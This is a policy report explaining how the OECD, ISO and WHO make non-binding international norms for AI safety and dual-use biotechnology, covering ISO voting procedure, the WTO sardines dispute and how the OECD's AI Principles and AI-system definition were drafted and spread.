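# Setting international norms for AI safety and dual-use biotechnology through the OECD, ISO and WHO

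## What are international standards and norms, and why do non-binding ones matter?

International standards and norms are rules that apply across borders, mostly without the force of law. Committees of engineers write some of them, governments negotiate others in international organisations, and many are unwritten. They cover the size of freight containers, the warning symbol for lasers and the labelling of tinned fish, and international bodies now also write them for artificial intelligence (AI) and research on dangerous pathogens. A company that ignores a voluntary standard breaks no law, but legislatures, customers and courts often start to rely on voluntary texts later, and ignoring them then becomes expensive or unlawful.

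### The terms

A *norm* is a shared expectation, written or unwritten, about how states, firms or researchers should behave. For example, many people now expect an AI company to test a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, even in countries where no law requires the test.

A *standard* is a written specification or set of requirements, voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) places standards between social norms, which are usually less explicit, and government regulations, which are compulsory. In one of the book's examples, fire companies from Washington, Philadelphia and New York came to help when much of Baltimore burned early in the twentieth century, but they stood largely idle because their hoses did not fit the city's hydrants. A standard for the connectors would have let them fight the fire.

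In everyday usage, "standard" can also refer to a binding rule. *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023), an explainer from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, cites the US federal "standard" for children's car seats. It runs to more than 18,000 words and specifies the temperature at which testers must wash the crash dummies' clothes. Because compliance is compulsory, it is a regulation as this report uses the term.

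*Soft law* refers to international texts that states endorse or commit to without taking on a legal obligation. One example is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Governments that adhere to it commit to promoting five principles, including that AI systems should be robust, secure and safe. A government that fails to promote them faces no legal penalty.

A *pilot norm* is a rule that one government, company or small group tries out before a formal international body takes it up. In 2009, for example, a group of companies that make DNA to order agreed to check their customers' orders for dangerous sequences, and in 2024 ISO published a standard that covers such checks.

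*Dual-use research* is research meant to do good whose results or methods could also cause harm. In 2011 two teams reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to know which mutations to watch for in wild viruses. The same knowledge could help someone build a pandemic strain.

AI safety and dual-use biology rely on voluntary rules for several reasons. An engineered virus or a copied AI model does not stay in the country where it was made, so any one country's law covers only part of the risk. Much of the expertise sits in companies and laboratories, and standards bodies give governments a way to draw on it. Treaties are also slow. The first international treaty of its kind on AI, a Council of Europe convention, opened for signature in September 2024, according to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe; the OECD's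 governments had adopted their Recommendation in May 2019, a year after deciding to convene an expert group. Peter Cihon, a researcher on AI governance, argued in the United Nations University's *AI & Global Governance* in 2019 that standards suit a fast-moving technology because a standards body normally publishes within four years of starting work. But strong enforcement can take much longer. In Cihon's own comparison, the OECD's principles on data privacy took nearly forty years to gain it.

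### Three bodies that write the rules

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental organisation of 38 countries, most of them rich democracies. Its members include the United States, Japan, Germany, Korea and Mexico, but not China, India, Russia or Brazil. Each member sends an ambassador to the governing Council, according to the OECD's *Members and partners*, and the European Union also takes part in the work. The Council adopts Decisions, which are legally binding on every member that did not abstain, and Recommendations, which are not legally binding. A Recommendation is still a political commitment, and the OECD says there is "an expectation that Adherents will do their best to implement them". Non-members can also adhere to the Recommendation on AI.

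The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies, one per country, rather than an intergovernmental body. Some members are private associations, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), and others are government agencies, as in China. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical and electronic technology, and it runs a joint committee on AI with ISO. Büthe and Mattli estimated in 2010 that ISO and IEC accounted for about 80 per cent of international product standards. Technical experts draft the standards and the national bodies vote on them. Many ISO standards describe a product. Others, called management-system standards, set requirements for an organisation's procedures, such as how it controls quality or limits its environmental impact. ISO cannot make anyone comply with either kind. It sells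 its standards, and the Ada Lovelace Institute notes that reading one can cost hundreds of pounds.

The World Health Organization (WHO) is the United Nations agency for health. Nearly every state belongs, although the United States gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave. Delegations from the member states meet each year as the World Health Assembly, which has stronger legal powers than the OECD or ISO. It can adopt treaties, which bind the states that ratify them, and has done so twice, on tobacco in 2003 and on pandemics in 2025. It can also adopt regulations on certain subjects, including the international spread of disease, which bind every member that does not opt out in time. Most of what the WHO publishes, including its manuals, guidelines and frameworks on laboratory safety and dual-use research, is advice that governments may follow or ignore. The WHO and the UN's Food and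 Agriculture Organization also jointly run the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which writes international food standards.

### How a voluntary text gains force

A legislature or regulator can cite a standard in a rule. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that the US workplace safety agency often refers to ANSI standards in its regulations, and often amends those regulations when ANSI updates the standards. A law can make compliance with a standard compulsory, or it can accept compliance as sufficient to meet a legal duty while leaving firms free to meet it another way. The European Union's harmonised standards take the second approach, though in practice following the standard is often the easiest route. Büthe and Mattli observed that standards were becoming the technical basis of laws "often and increasingly", and in their account a standard becomes legally binding only when it is used in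 law this way.

Without any new law, a ministry can make compliance with a standard a condition of its equipment orders, which binds any supplier that wants the contract. The pressure is strongest where the state is a large buyer, as it is for medical and laboratory equipment. Private buyers also set such conditions. Purchasing managers use standards to tell suppliers what they want and to keep quality consistent, and they may ask for a certificate from an outside auditor as proof. This kind of testing, auditing and certification is called *conformity assessment*. Customer demand can lead many companies to adopt a standard. According to the United Nations University essay, hundreds of thousands of companies in more than 170 countries had put environmental standards into effect at considerable expense. That figure measures only adoption, and a later section covers the evidence on whether the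 companies then polluted less.

Courts can also give non-binding standards legal weight. A judge deciding whether a company took reasonable care may look to a published standard for what careful companies do. Compliance can then protect a firm from liability, and departure from the standard can count against it. But the protection is limited. The Ada Lovelace Institute draws a comparison with medicine, where complying with a standard does not necessarily absolve a doctor who has caused harm, and where courts commonly hear expert witnesses on what treatment would have been reasonable. The institute cites no judgment in which an AI standard decided a case, so the legal effect of AI standards remains largely untested.

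### The trade-law route

Trade law applies to governments. As countries cut their tariffs in the decades after the Second World War, differences between national standards became a more visible obstacle to trade. Some were accidents of history, and others were disguised protectionism. Büthe and Mattli describe a 1986 Japanese ski standard that no foreign manufacturer met, supposedly needed because Japanese snow was different. They also cite an estimate that by 1998 divergent standards were costing the United States $20–40 billion in lost sales.

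The World Trade Organization (WTO) *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, in force since 1995, distinguishes *technical regulations* from *standards*. Both cover product characteristics or production methods, but only technical regulations are mandatory. The agreement's central duty, in Article 2.4, applies when a government needs a technical regulation and a relevant international standard exists or is about to be completed. The government must then use that standard, or the relevant parts of it, as a basis for its regulation.

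The article contains one exception. A government may depart from the standard where it would be an "ineffective or inappropriate means" of achieving a legitimate objective, for instance because of the country's climate or geography or because of a fundamental technological problem. The agreement has an open list of legitimate objectives, which includes national security, the prevention of deceptive practices, and the protection of health, safety and the environment. Some measures also fall outside the agreement altogether:

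- services;
- specifications that public bodies write for their own purchases, which come under a separate agreement on government procurement;
- measures on food safety and on animal and plant health, which come under another agreement with a similar duty of its own.

Other provisions also encourage governments to follow international standards. A regulation that serves one of the listed objectives and accords with an international standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, and a complainant would have to rebut that presumption. A government that departs from the standard in a way that may significantly affect trade must notify the other members early and take their comments into account. The agreement's code of practice for standards bodies requires them, too, to use international standards as a basis for their own. Büthe and Mattli credit the agreement with speeding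 up a shift from national to international standards that was already under way. In the mid-1980s the vast majority of new product standards were national, but by 2010 the overwhelming majority were international in substance, even where a country published them under its own name.

A dispute over tinned sardines shows how much force the duty can have. A European regulation of 1989 allowed only one species to be sold as preserved sardines: *Sardina pilchardus*, which lives mainly in the north-east Atlantic, the Mediterranean and the Black Sea. Peru exported a related Pacific species, *Sardinops sagax*. A Codex standard from 1978, voluntary like all Codex standards, reserved the plain name "sardines" for the European fish but allowed twenty other species to use the word with a qualifier, such as the name of a country, so "Peruvian sardines" would have been acceptable. Peru began proceedings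 at the WTO in March 2001, and the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeal tribunal, decided the case in September 2002 in *European Communities* (2002).

Europe argued that the duty did not apply to its regulation because the regulation was older than the trade agreement. The Appellate Body disagreed, holding that the duty is continuing and covers regulations already in force. Europe next argued that only standards adopted by consensus count. The Appellate Body held that the agreement does not require consensus, since its drafters had left that condition out of a definition they otherwise took largely from ISO and IEC. Europe also claimed to have used the Codex standard as a basis, because its regulation matched the clause that reserved the plain name for *Sardina pilchardus*. The Appellate Body replied that a government may not pick the parts of a standard it likes, and that a regulation that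 contradicts a standard cannot be based on it.

The remaining question was whether the exception applied. Europe argued that its consumers understood "sardines" to mean only *Sardina pilchardus*, so the Codex labels would mislead them. The Appellate Body's ruling on this point helped regulating governments. *Trade Description of Sardines*, from the Office of the US Trade Representative, explains in its summary that the complaining country must prove the international standard is effective and appropriate for the regulator's aims. Peru had produced enough evidence to do so, and Europe lost.

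The remedy gave Peru less than the Codex text would have. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1181/2003* (2003) allows other species to be labelled "sardines" if the word is joined to their scientific name. The Commission judged that a geographic name alone was not distinctive enough, so the label could read "Sardines *Sardinops sagax*" but not simply "Peruvian sardines". Peru and the European Communities told the WTO in July 2003 that they had settled. The European Communities had to change a binding law because of a voluntary text, but they kept some say over the terms. Such a result is harder to get now, because the Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals in December 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new members.

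How far the duty would apply to AI or biology is unsettled. The agreement covers products, such as a medical device that contains AI or a machine that prints DNA. A model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service, which the agreement does not cover, and the conduct of a research project is not obviously a product or a service. The duty also depends on which body issued the text. The agreement defines an international body as one whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of all WTO members. ISO fits that definition much better than the OECD, whose Council decides which countries may begin talks on joining, so an OECD Recommendation probably would not trigger the duty by itself.

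Where the duty does apply, it can cover laws passed before the standard existed. The panel in the sardines case warned that, on Europe's contrary reading, any country could avoid a future international standard by legislating first, and the Appellate Body endorsed that reasoning. A country that already has an AI or biosecurity law therefore has a reason to take part when ISO drafts a standard on the same subject, since it may later have to bring its law into line with that standard.

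## How does a proposal become an ISO standard?

An ISO standard goes through up to seven stages, usually over about three years, and each stage leaves less room to change the text than the one before. ISO/IEC (2026), *Directives, Part 1*, sets out the current rules, which took effect on 5 October 2026 and are the first to apply one procedure in both organisations. ISO and IEC designed the rules around the WTO's six principles for international standards, including openness, transparency and consensus. Those principles help determine whether a standard counts as international, and so whether the trade-law duty described above applies.

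### Who takes part

ISO divides its work among technical committees, each covering a field such as biotechnology, and many of these have subcommittees. Each committee has a secretariat, run by one national standards body, that circulates drafts, keeps the timetable and nominates the Chair, who has no vote. The secretariat and the Chair must set aside their national positions.

Each country has one vote. Its national standards body can join a committee as a *P-member* ("participating"), which must vote on every proposal and draft but may abstain. It can instead join as an *O-member* ("observing"), which receives the documents and may comment and attend meetings. If a P-member misses a vote and does not satisfactorily answer a reminder within four weeks, ISO demotes it to O-member.

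Companies, universities and campaign groups have no vote. They take part mainly through a *national mirror committee*, which the national standards body convenes to settle the country's comments and votes. Germany's mirror committee for biotechnology is DIN's *NA 176-09-02 AA Biotechnology*, which takes its programme entirely from ISO's biotechnology committee. After the ISO committee met in 2014, the German groups scheduled meetings to assess the results and prepare the next round of international work, according to BIO Deutschland's *International standardisation for biotechnology*. BIO Deutschland, an industry association, planned to send an observer to each meeting.

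Non-profit organisations that work internationally can also apply for *liaison* status, which needs the approval of two-thirds of the P-members voting. There are three categories:

- Category A organisations may attend committee meetings, propose new standards and send experts, who may lead the drafting. Their comments get the same treatment as a country's.
- Category B gives intergovernmental organisations access to the documents.
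- Category C organisations join a single working group and cannot lead it.

Liaison organisations cannot vote. Only non-profits can hold liaison status, which excludes AI companies. Their engineers usually take part as experts appointed by a national standards body or a trade association.

### From an idea to a working draft

The *preliminary stage* is optional. A committee can register a preliminary work item to explore a subject that is not ready for a standard, such as an emerging technology. An existing working group or a temporary group studies the subject and may write an outline or a first draft. The item has no target dates, but ISO now cancels it if it does not become a formal proposal within 24 months.

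At the *proposal stage*, a national standards body, the committee's secretariat, another committee, a category A liaison organisation or ISO's management can propose a new standard. The proposer makes the written case for it and nominates a project leader. The proposer must also supply at least an outline of the text, and should make every effort to supply a full first draft, so it often holds the pen before the project formally exists. The P-members then vote. The ballot lasts 12 weeks, or eight if the Chair shortens it after consulting the proposer and ISO's central office. The project starts if it meets two conditions:

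- Two-thirds of the P-members voting are in favour. Abstentions do not count, and neither do votes against that come without a written justification.
- At least five P-members both vote in favour and name experts to work on the project. In a committee with 16 or fewer P-members, four are enough.

These conditions are not very demanding. In a large committee, five countries could outvote two and start a project if everyone else abstained, since five of seven is 71 per cent. If the vote succeeds but too few countries offer experts, the proposer can ask for another four weeks to find them. The vote also sets the project's scope, and widening it later takes another two-thirds vote.

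At the *preparatory stage*, a working group writes the working draft. P-members and liaison organisations appoint its members. Experts from P-members and category A organisations serve in a personal capacity, while people from category C organisations speak for their organisation. Someone without an appointment can attend only as a guest, for at most two meetings. The project leader manages the drafting, sometimes with an editor, who must follow the group's instructions. Any part of the text can change within the agreed scope. The stage has no fixed length beyond the project's target dates, and it ends when the group reaches consensus on a draft.

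### The committee draft and the meaning of consensus

The secretariat next sends a *committee draft* to all P-members and O-members, who have eight weeks to comment, or up to 16 if the Chair allows it. This is the main opportunity for countries to influence the technical content. The committee must respond to every comment and may circulate several revised drafts, which the working group usually prepares.

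The Chair can also skip this stage. ISO (2026) told its members in a May circular that the Chair would no longer need a committee decision to do this. The rules advise against skipping the stage where that could compromise consensus or the quality of the text, but the Chair judges whether it could, together with the secretariat and the project's leaders.

A committee draft moves to the next stage when the Chair judges that the P-members have reached consensus. ISO/IEC define consensus as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus also requires trying to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments, but it does not require unanimity.

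An objection counts as sustained opposition only if the objectors raise it at minuted meetings, maintain it, and make up an important part of the interest concerned. It must also conflict with what the rest of the committee has agreed. The committee's leaders decide case by case whether an objection qualifies. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but if they fail, they can record it and carry on. The objectors can then appeal. If the Chair is unsure whether a revised draft has consensus, a two-thirds vote of the P-members can be enough to move it forward.

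Objectors therefore get a hearing but no veto, and the Chair has considerable discretion. This stops a single company from blocking a safety requirement that the rest of the committee wants, but it also lets the committee go ahead without one that only a few safety specialists are asking for.

### The enquiry vote

At the *enquiry stage*, ISO sends the draft to every national standards body, including those that do not belong to the committee, for a 12-week vote. Each may vote for or against or abstain, and may attach comments. A vote in favour cannot be conditional on a change to the text, and a vote against must give technical reasons. The draft has to pass two tests:

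- at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour;
- no more than one-quarter of all the votes cast, by P-members and everyone else, are against.

Abstentions drop out of both counts, as do votes against that come without technical comments. The table works through some cases.

| Votes cast | P-member votes in favour | All votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 P-members: 21 for, 7 against | 21 of 28 (75%) | 7 of 28 (25%) | Passes |
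| The same, plus 4 O-members: 2 for, 2 against | 21 of 28 (75%) | 9 of 32 (28.1%) | Fails |
| As in the second row, but 2 of the 7 opposing P-members abstain | 21 of 26 (80.8%) | 7 of 30 (23.3%) | Passes |
| 30 P-members: 20 for, 10 against; plus 10 O-members, all for | 20 of 30 (66.7%) | 10 of 40 (25%) | Passes |

When only P-members vote, the second test is stricter, because a draft with no more than a quarter of votes against has at least three-quarters in favour. The two-thirds test matters only when support for the draft is higher among the other countries than among the P-members. In the second row, two observers that may have had no part in the drafting defeat a text that three-quarters of the P-members support. Abstentions matter in negotiations because a country that cannot support a draft can still help it pass by abstaining, as the third row shows. One abstention would not have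 been enough in that case, since eight votes against out of 31 is 25.8 per cent.

These numbers are realistic. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026), the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology, listed 25 P-members and one O-member for its plenary meeting in May 2026.

After the vote, the working group reviews the comments and advises the Chair. If the draft passed and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. If it passed but the group wants technical changes, the new text needs another vote, either as a final draft or in a second, eight-week enquiry. If it failed, the committee can revise it and hold another enquiry, take it back to the committee stage, turn it into a lighter type of document or cancel the project.

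### The final draft and publication

A *final draft* goes to all national standards bodies for a six-week vote under the same two tests. They can only approve or reject it, because ISO makes no technical or editorial changes at this stage except to correct errors. It keeps any comments for the next revision. A rejected draft goes back to the committee, which can revise it, publish it as a lighter document or drop it. ISO publishes an approved draft within six weeks.

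The committee gives each standard a *stability date*, the year until which it expects the text to stay the same. For a first edition, this date can be at most five years away. The committee must then confirm, revise or withdraw the standard, though it can start a revision earlier. Each confirmation can last up to 12 years.

### Shorter routes

An organisation that already has a finished text can skip the drafting stages. ISO long had a "fast-track" procedure for this, and the joint information-technology committee had a similar one. In October 2026 a single *adoption process* replaced both, as ISO explained in its circular. A P-member, the committee's secretariat or a category A liaison organisation can propose a document from any source if the organisation that published it consents. A consortium or other organisation can also apply to become a "Recognized Submitter" and then propose its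 own documents.

The P-members first hold a four-week vote on whether to consider the document. If two-thirds agree, the text goes directly to the 12-week enquiry vote. If it passes and the comments can wait until a later revision, ISO publishes it. If the comments call for immediate changes, the adoption fails, unless the originating organisation agreed beforehand to let the document enter the ordinary process. National standards bodies therefore vote on another organisation's wording almost as it stands. The two ballots and the publication work take about 22 weeks, plus any time the secretariat needs in between. The originating organisation keeps the copyright in its own version and can remain in charge of revisions, though ISO members would have to adopt each new version.

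Committees can also publish documents that need less agreement than a full standard. The first three types in the table go through an eight-week ballot.

| Document | What it may contain | Who approves it | How long it can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical Specification | Requirements, typically on a subject still under development | Two-thirds of P-members voting | No fixed limit; first review within five years |
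| Publicly Available Specification | Requirements, where the market needs them urgently | A simple majority of P-members voting | Six years |
| Technical Report | Information only | A simple majority of P-members voting | No fixed limit; first review within five years |
| International Workshop Agreement | Whatever the participants agree | The participants in a workshop, by consensus | Six years |

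The workshop agreement is the most open of these. Any organisation can propose a workshop or register for one without being appointed by a national standards body. ISO's technical management board has to approve the proposal, and the organisers must announce the first meeting at least 90 days ahead. ISO then publishes what the participants agree without a vote of its members, unless someone appeals. The agreement carries less authority because members do not vote on it, and ISO must withdraw it or turn it into another type of document within six years. A workshop agreement or a specification can serve as a trial version of a later standard, so both are useful for pilot norms.

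### The committees for AI and biotechnology

The AI committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42 for short), is a subcommittee of ISO/IEC JTC 1. According to the parent committee's *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2026), 47 national standards bodies and more than 4,500 experts take part in JTC 1, which has over 500 standards in development.

ISO and IEC created SC 42 in 2017, and it first met in April 2018. ANSI, the American national standards body, holds the secretariat. Wael Diab, also from the United States, has chaired SC 42 from the start and is due to stay until the end of 2027. The working groups' leadership is more international. In November 2024, the convenors of the five main groups came from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China, and those of the groups SC 42 shares with other committees came from Europe, South Africa, Australia and Japan (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024).

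SC 42 writes general standards on AI and advises committees that deal with AI in a particular field, such as medical equipment or railways. It has grown quickly. In December 2020 ISO counted 31 participating and 16 observing members, six published standards and 22 in development. ISO now credits the subcommittee with 59 standards that contribute to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. ISO also lists 26 category A liaison organisations, including the OECD, UNESCO, the European Commission, Consumers International and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil-society groups. As a category A liaison, the OECD can propose an AI standard to ISO and send experts to help write it.

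ISO set up its biotechnology committee, ISO/TC 276, in 2013, and DIN, the German national standards body, holds the secretariat. The committee's scope covers terminology, biobanks (stores of biological samples), analytical methods, the processing of cells and related material, data and measurement. It has two subcommittees, one on analytical methods and one on miniature models of organs. Although TC 276 produced the 2024 standard on DNA synthesis, its scope does not mention biosecurity or misuse. The scope also excludes subjects that belong to TC 212, the committee on medical laboratories.

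TC 276 normally works on industrial and scientific subjects. ISO (2026) listed two of the committee's proposals as out for ballot in July 2026, a vocabulary for monitoring processes in biomanufacturing and a standard on data about marine biological material. The committee's liaison organisations are mostly biobanking, measurement and research bodies. They include the WHO's cancer agency, but not the WHO itself or the OECD. Someone who wanted an ISO standard on dual-use research would therefore find less relevant expertise there than SC 42 has for AI, and might first have to persuade members that the subject is within the committee's scope.

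### Three years and the pace of AI

Until October 2026, committees could choose between development tracks of different lengths. Most proposals on ISO's July list were on a 36-month track, and some were on 24- or 18-month tracks. ISO now cancels any project that has not reached the enquiry stage within 30 months of entering the work programme, or the final-draft stage within 36 months. A full standard can get one extension of up to 12 months.

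The limit doesn't cover the beginning or end of the process. A two-year preliminary stage and the proposal ballot can come before it, and the final vote and publication can take up to 24 weeks after it. With the extension, a standard could take more than six and a half years without missing any of these deadlines. The default periods for voting and commenting add up to only 38 weeks, so most of the three years goes on drafting, answering comments and waiting for meetings.

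ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, took a little over four years to go from an advisory group to publication. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, SC 42 set up the group in October 2019, then approved a study justifying the standard in April 2020 and a project plan that October. ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023. When the group began, OpenAI's GPT-2 was among the best public language models, and it could write a few coherent paragraphs. By the time the standard was published, OpenAI had released GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4.

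A project that a committee accepts in December 2026 has until December 2029 to reach its final draft. The standard could come out in mid-2030, and its first edition could remain unchanged until 2035 unless the committee reopened it sooner. A test designed for the models of 2026 would probably be out of date well before 2035.

A standard for procedures can last longer than one for models. For example, a company can be required to assess the risks of each new system, whatever that system can do. This is one reason to write AI standards about management, though they give less guidance on which risks are acceptable. For more specific technical rules, a committee can publish a specification first and convert it to a standard later, if enough P-members are willing to supply experts for both rounds of work.

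## How did the OECD write its AI Principles, and how did they spread?

The OECD took a year to write its AI Principles, about a third of the usual time for an ISO standard. Its committee on digital policy agreed to convene an expert group in May 2018, and ministers adopted the Principles in a Recommendation on 22 May 2019. The Recommendation contains five principles for everyone who develops or operates AI and five recommendations to governments. It also defines an "AI system", and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have copied that definition, with small changes, into binding law.

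### How the OECD makes a Recommendation

A Recommendation starts in one of the OECD's committees, where delegates from member governments and partner countries meet. The committee responsible for AI dates from 1982 and has been called the Digital Policy Committee since 2024, according to the OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024). The committee may ask outside experts to do the groundwork. It then writes a draft, consults other OECD bodies and proposes the text to the Council.

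Under the OECD's founding convention, the Council makes Recommendations by mutual agreement of all members. A government can abstain and let the others go ahead, but any government that objects can block the text. No single country can do that at ISO. This gives negotiators a reason to keep the wording general. The process can still be quick because it has no equivalent of ISO's 12-week ballots.

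After adoption, non-members can adhere. The committee must report to the Council on how governments are implementing the text and whether it is still relevant. It delivered its first report on the AI Principles in April 2024. The next is due within five years of the May 2024 revision, with later ones at least every ten years. The Council can revise the text in response to a report.

### The expert group

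The OECD held a forum on AI in 2016 and a conference in 2017. In May 2018 the committee asked for principles that would foster "trust in and adoption of AI". This request was an example of agenda-setting, which means deciding which problems a body takes up and how it defines them. A group asked to prevent catastrophic accidents, rather than to help AI spread, might have written a different text.

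The OECD lists 55 members of the group. Thirty-three represented the European Commission or one of 23 countries, though several were academics rather than officials. Nine came from the OECD's advisory bodies for business, trade unions, civil society and internet engineers, and two of these worked for IBM and Microsoft. The OECD invited the other 13 individually, including Jack Clark of OpenAI, Verity Harding of DeepMind, and researchers from Harvard and MIT. Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had members in the group although they did not belong to the OECD, but China and India had none.

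Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister, chaired both the expert group and the committee that would receive its work. Wael Diab, the chair of ISO's AI subcommittee, contributed to the subgroups.

The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. MIT hosted one meeting and the UAE's AI ministry hosted another. The last took place at the World Government Summit, an annual event in Dubai. A Mexican telecommunications regulator and a Slovenian AI researcher led a subgroup on the question "What is AI?" A US science official and a French research director led another on the life cycle of an AI system.

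### What the experts settled and what governments changed

The experts settled the structure. They produced five principles, four recommendations on national policy and one on international cooperation, according to a presentation by the OECD director Andrew Wyckoff (Wyckoff (2019), in *AI at the OECD*). The adopted Recommendation has the same five principles and five recommendations. The committee approved its draft on Friday 15 March (Dixon (2019), in *OECD draft Council Recommendation of AI is now final*), at a special meeting about a month after the experts' last session, so governments had little time to change the structure.

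The definition of an AI system changed more. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) traces the experts' version to a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which describes AI as an agent that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. The experts defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can influence its environment by making recommendations, predictions or decisions for a given set of objectives. They said it does this by perceiving an environment, turning what it perceives into models, and using the models to work out options.

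The Recommendation kept the first part, left out the three steps, and specified that the objectives are "human-defined". But the steps reappeared in the US National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, whose definition opens with the Recommendation's sentence, nearly word for word, and continues with perceiving, abstracting into models and formulating options. Wording from an informal group can end up in a statute even if governments leave it out of the text they adopt.

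The experts also listed the stages of an AI system's life cycle, and governments used this list to make clear that the principles apply from design to operation. The original list had two levels of stages. In 2024 the OECD replaced it with a single-level list of seven, from planning and design to retirement, partly because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was already using a simpler version.

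### From 42 governments to the G20

The first adherents were the OECD's 36 members at the time and six other countries: Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania (AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019)). By December 2023 there were 46, according to the committee's report to the Council (OECD (2024)). The four newcomers were Egypt, Malta, Singapore and Ukraine.

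The G20, a forum of large economies, took up the text much faster. Its trade and digital ministers endorsed the principles on 9 June 2019, according to Informa Connect's *OECD Recommendation and G20 Ministerial Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Its leaders welcomed a set of G20 AI Principles drawn from the OECD's at their Osaka summit later that month. Japan, which chaired the G20 that year, had also hosted the 2016 meeting of G7 ministers that Wyckoff identified as the start of the OECD's AI work.

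The G20 includes China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, none of which had adhered to the Recommendation. Of these, only Russia had a representative in the expert group. These countries could accept or refuse the principles, but the wording was largely finished. India gained a formal role in July 2024, when the OECD merged its AI work with the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative.

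### The definition, word by word

The OECD Council revised the definition on 8 November 2023. The table shows the old and new versions beside three other texts: the European Commission's 2021 draft of the EU AI Act, the Act as adopted, and the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU.

| Element | OECD, 2019 | Commission draft, 2021 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 | Council of Europe convention, 2024 |
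|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | "machine-based system" | "software" made with listed techniques | "machine-based system" | as OECD 2023 | as OECD 2023 |
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | as OECD 2023 | as OECD 2023 |
| What it does | can "make" outputs | can "generate outputs" | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | as OECD 2023 | as OECD 2023 |
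| Outputs | predictions, recommendations, decisions | the same three, plus "content" | the same three, plus "content" | as OECD 2023 | as OECD 2023 |
| Effect | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "influencing the environments they interact with" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | as OECD 2023 | "may influence", otherwise the same |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | not mentioned | systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | as OECD 2019 | as OECD 2023 |
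| Adaptiveness | not mentioned | not mentioned | systems vary in "adaptiveness after deployment" | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | as OECD 2023 |

The borrowing went in both directions, which Sun and colleagues call a "bidirectional feedback loop". The Commission's draft, which a Council of Europe study quotes, took the phrase "for a given set of human-defined objectives" from the OECD. It also included "content" among the outputs two years before the OECD, which added the word in 2023 to make clear that the definition covers generative AI. The OECD also replaced "real" with "physical", partly to match other international texts. Its explanatory memorandum says that the revision was meant to support alignment with work under way in the EU. EU negotiators reached a deal on the Act a month after the revision.

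Sources disagree about which version of the OECD's definition of AI the EU AI Act used. The OECD reported that the Act used the updated 2023 version, while Custis, Walker and colleagues list it under the 2019 version in *Lineage Entries*, a collection on legal definitions of AI. Both are partly right. Most of the Act's definition matches the 2023 text, but its phrase on autonomy comes from the 2019 version.

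The OECD and Council of Europe texts mention autonomy and adaptiveness in a separate sentence about how AI systems differ, which does not exclude any system from the definition. The EU's AI Act puts both in the definition itself, so a company could argue in court that a tool with no autonomy is not an AI system under the Act. It could not make the same argument about adaptiveness, because the Act says only that a system "may" adapt.

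Two of the 2023 changes matter for safety. *What is AI?*, an OECD article explaining the revision, gives language models as an example of implicit objectives, because a model learns to imitate human text and its engineers may not know what objectives are implicit in the data. The article also warns that if a system changes after release, earlier assurances about its safety may no longer hold.

In the collection by Custis and colleagues, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticizes the new wording. She argues that "infers" suggests human thought to a lay reader and does not fit older rule-based AI. She also points out that the definition would cover a traditional weather forecasting system and no longer mentions the people who set the objectives. The OECD partly answers these criticisms by saying that "infers" also covers the stage at which developers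 build the system, that objectives can always be traced back to a human, and that regulators may need extra criteria to narrow the definition for a particular use.

Sun and colleagues identify a problem that is harder to fix, the unclear boundary between an AI system and the AI model inside it. For the 2019 experts, a model was a representation of the outside world, somewhat like a map that the rest of the system uses. By 2024 the OECD was also using "model" for any function that turns inputs into outputs, including one that chooses the system's actions. This ambiguity does little harm in a voluntary text. But the EU AI Act gives model providers and system providers different duties, so a regulator may have to decide whether a company that modified a chatbot changed the model or only the software around it. Sun and colleagues propose limiting "model" to the trained parameters and the architecture,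 and counting everything else, including the interface, as part of the system.

### What the 2024 revision added on safety

The 2019 safety principle already covered foreseeable misuse as well as normal use. Under it, developers and operators should also manage risks throughout a system's life cycle. On 3 May 2024 the Council added that mechanisms should be in place, "as appropriate", so that people can override, repair or safely decommission systems that could cause undue harm or that "exhibit undesired behaviour". According to the committee's report, this addition came out of discussions about humans losing control of AI, a main topic at Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023.

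The Council also added a call for safeguards against intentional and unintentional misuse and against uses the developer did not intend. The committee gave cyber-attacks and disinformation as examples of intentional misuse. The Council moved the passage on risk management from the safety principle to the accountability principle because the committee had concluded that risk management applied to all five principles.

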